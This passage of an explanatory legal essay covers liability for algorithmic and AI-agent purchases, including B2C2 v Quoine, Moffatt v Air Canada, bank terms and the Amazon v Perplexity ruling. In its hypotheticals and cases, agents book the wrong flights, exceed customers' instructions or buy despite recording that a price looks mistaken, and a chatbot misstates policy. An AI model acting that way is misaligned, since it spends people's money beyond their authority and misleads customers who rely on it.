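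The court considered what the programmer knew between writing the program and the trade. A programmer who learned of a mistake in that period and left the program running to profit from it would lose the case. Knowledge gained after the trade didn't count. B2C2's programmer sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" the morning after the trades, but Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed only what he knew by that morning.

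The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running. Boonen had already lowered it twice, to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and never saw a real possibility that anyone would pay it. The majority found no reason to set the trades aside. According to Asia Law Network, it also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling the trades.

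Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had criticised the trial judge's similar approach. They thought it unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a mistake that hadn't happened yet. They also warned that if only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, anyone who traded by program would be immune, however obvious the other side's error. The majority replied that the programmer need foresee only the type of mistake, not its details. This only partly answers the criticism, because a programmer who honestly never considers extreme prices may still keep a windfall that a more thoughtful one would lose.

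One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises his test as whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that a fundamental error had occurred. Trades at 250 times the market price would easily meet it. This test is fairer to someone whose program has malfunctioned, and it doesn't require a court to work out what a programmer was thinking years earlier.

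Quoine's missed update started the failure, and Quoine could have blocked trades at absurd prices on its own exchange. The majority's result creates better incentives in one respect, because making Quoine pay gives it a reason to block such trades in future. But B2C2 had done nothing to earn more than 3,000 extra bitcoin.

Under the majority's test, a seller has a good argument for cancelling purchases made by a program written to buy anything listed at under 2% of its usual price, because most of those purchases will come from mistakes. The argument is weaker if the program simply buys the cheapest printer each month, since its programmer probably wasn't trying to exploit errors.

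This reasoning fits an AI agent poorly, because its maker can't know in advance how it will respond to each offer. An agent might even record that a price looks like a mistake and then buy anyway. The majority's reasoning about deterministic programs doesn't settle whether a court would treat the owner as knowing what the agent recorded.

### Promises made by a seller's chatbot

Sellers are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

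Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt had relied on the answer in good faith. A shop whose AI agent offers 25% off should still expect to honour the discount. It would have a better defence against someone who tricked the agent into selling a valuable item for a dollar, because that buyer would know the price was wrong.

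### When the customer authorised the agent

A customer whose own agent buys the wrong thing is in a weaker position. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an offer that removes the checked bags. The customer authorised the spending, and the airline delivered what the agent ordered. The airline had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the law on mistaken prices wouldn't help the customer.

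US payment rules mainly protect people from payments they didn't authorise. They differ for credit and debit cards:

| | Credit card | Debit card or bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | the person paying had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder didn't benefit | the person paying had no actual authority, and the customer didn't benefit |
| If the customer gave someone access | depends on the authority the customer gave or appeared to give | the customer is normally liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments |
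| Most the customer pays for an unauthorised payment | $50 | $50 if reported promptly, more after a delay |
| Goods not delivered as agreed | the customer can dispute the charge | federal rules give no similar right, though the card network's may |

Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and could therefore argue that he never authorised it to buy them. But he had logged it in to shops where his cards were saved, which might have made it appear authorised. His position would have been worse with a debit card, because under the official guidance a customer who gives a card to someone, such as a relative, is liable even if that person spends more than the customer allowed.

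That guidance concerns people, and it is unclear whether software counts as a person who can exceed its authority. Calling the agent a tool may not help the customer, because the customer would then be making the payment. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks treat an agent like someone the customer has given a card.

In November 2026, Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in writing that they are responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts, according to a TechCrunch article cited in *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if hackers steal the login from the AI company. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this extra liability.

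The terms may not always be enforceable. Federal law doesn't let a bank's agreement remove a consumer's rights under the debit rules. Because the customer didn't give a hacker access, the customer would have a stronger claim after a theft than after an agent's mistake. The debit rules cover only consumers' accounts, so a shop whose agent overspends from a business account can't rely on them.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said it would restrict agents until it had worked out who is liable for payments they authorise. The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

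### What the Perplexity ruling decided

Amazon had obtained a court order keeping the AI shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the order on August 4, 2026, and left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

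Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentional access to a computer without permission. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agent takes pictures of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help, and that the agent is a tool, not a person.

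PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) calls the person who directs the agent "the one responsible". That fairly describes access to the website, but the court didn't decide who pays for an unwanted purchase. The agent's developer may still be liable, just as a carmaker may owe damages for a crash caused by faulty brakes even though someone else was driving.

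The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The same passage, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including claims for harm. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the result depended on how this particular agent connects to websites. The same law could lead to a different result for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly.

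Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. A customer who sends an agent to a shop that forbids agents might therefore face a dispute with the shop as well as a bill for the wrong goods.

### Who should pay

Wagman suggests that whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of booking a $1,000 non-refundable flight on the wrong weekend, an expected loss of $10. The customer could check the dates in two minutes, at a cost of $1 in time. The agent's maker could have its software compare the dates with the request, perhaps for a cent per booking. The bank sees only the airline and the amount, so it can't prevent the mistake. On these invented figures, the maker should pay because its check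 costs the least.

If the customer asked only for "a weekend in June", the software has no correct date to check. The cheapest solution therefore depends on the failure:

| What went wrong | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| the customer's instruction was vague | the customer, or the maker if the agent could easily have asked |
| the agent misread a clear instruction | the agent's maker |
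| the shop misled the agent or hid a fee | the shop |
| a payment exceeded a signed limit | the payment company that should have checked it |

A mandate can help show which of these happened, though Wagman points out that it can't prove the agent understood what the customer wanted.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. When the instructions are clear, this is better than making customers pay for everything, because customers can't inspect or repair a language model, whereas its maker can correct an error for everyone at once. Making customers pay is simpler, however, and prevents them from blaming an agent for a purchase they merely regret. Provider liability also works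 less well for a free agent that people run on their own computers, because there may be no company behind it with money to pay.

Shops can reasonably argue that they shouldn't bear the loss when they deliver exactly what an agent ordered. If they had to cover every mistake, many would block agents. Wagman's precedent from the card industry suggests a narrower rule. When chip cards arrived, the party that hadn't adopted the technology became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. Similarly, a shop that refused to check mandates could be liable for purchases that a check would have blocked. If the shop checked but the agent's company failed to pass on the customer's instructions, that company would pay.

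Card issuers can spread losses across many customers, but they have little control over an agent's choices. Kiplinger says American Express is the only card provider currently offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. An issuer that earns $2 on each $100 purchase would lose all its fee income if it fully refunded one purchase in 50. If it recovered half the refunded money through returns, it would lose all its fee income at one in 25. This protection is therefore practical only if agents rarely make mistakes or the issuer limits which agents and purchases it covers.

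Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment standards will settle among themselves who bears the loss, because each would prefer it to fall on another. She runs an AI company, Integria AI, so she isn't a neutral observer, but the banks' new terms support her point. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that requirement to disappear. While it remains, a user who approves flights for the wrong weekend will find it hard to blame the agent if the approval screen showed the dates.
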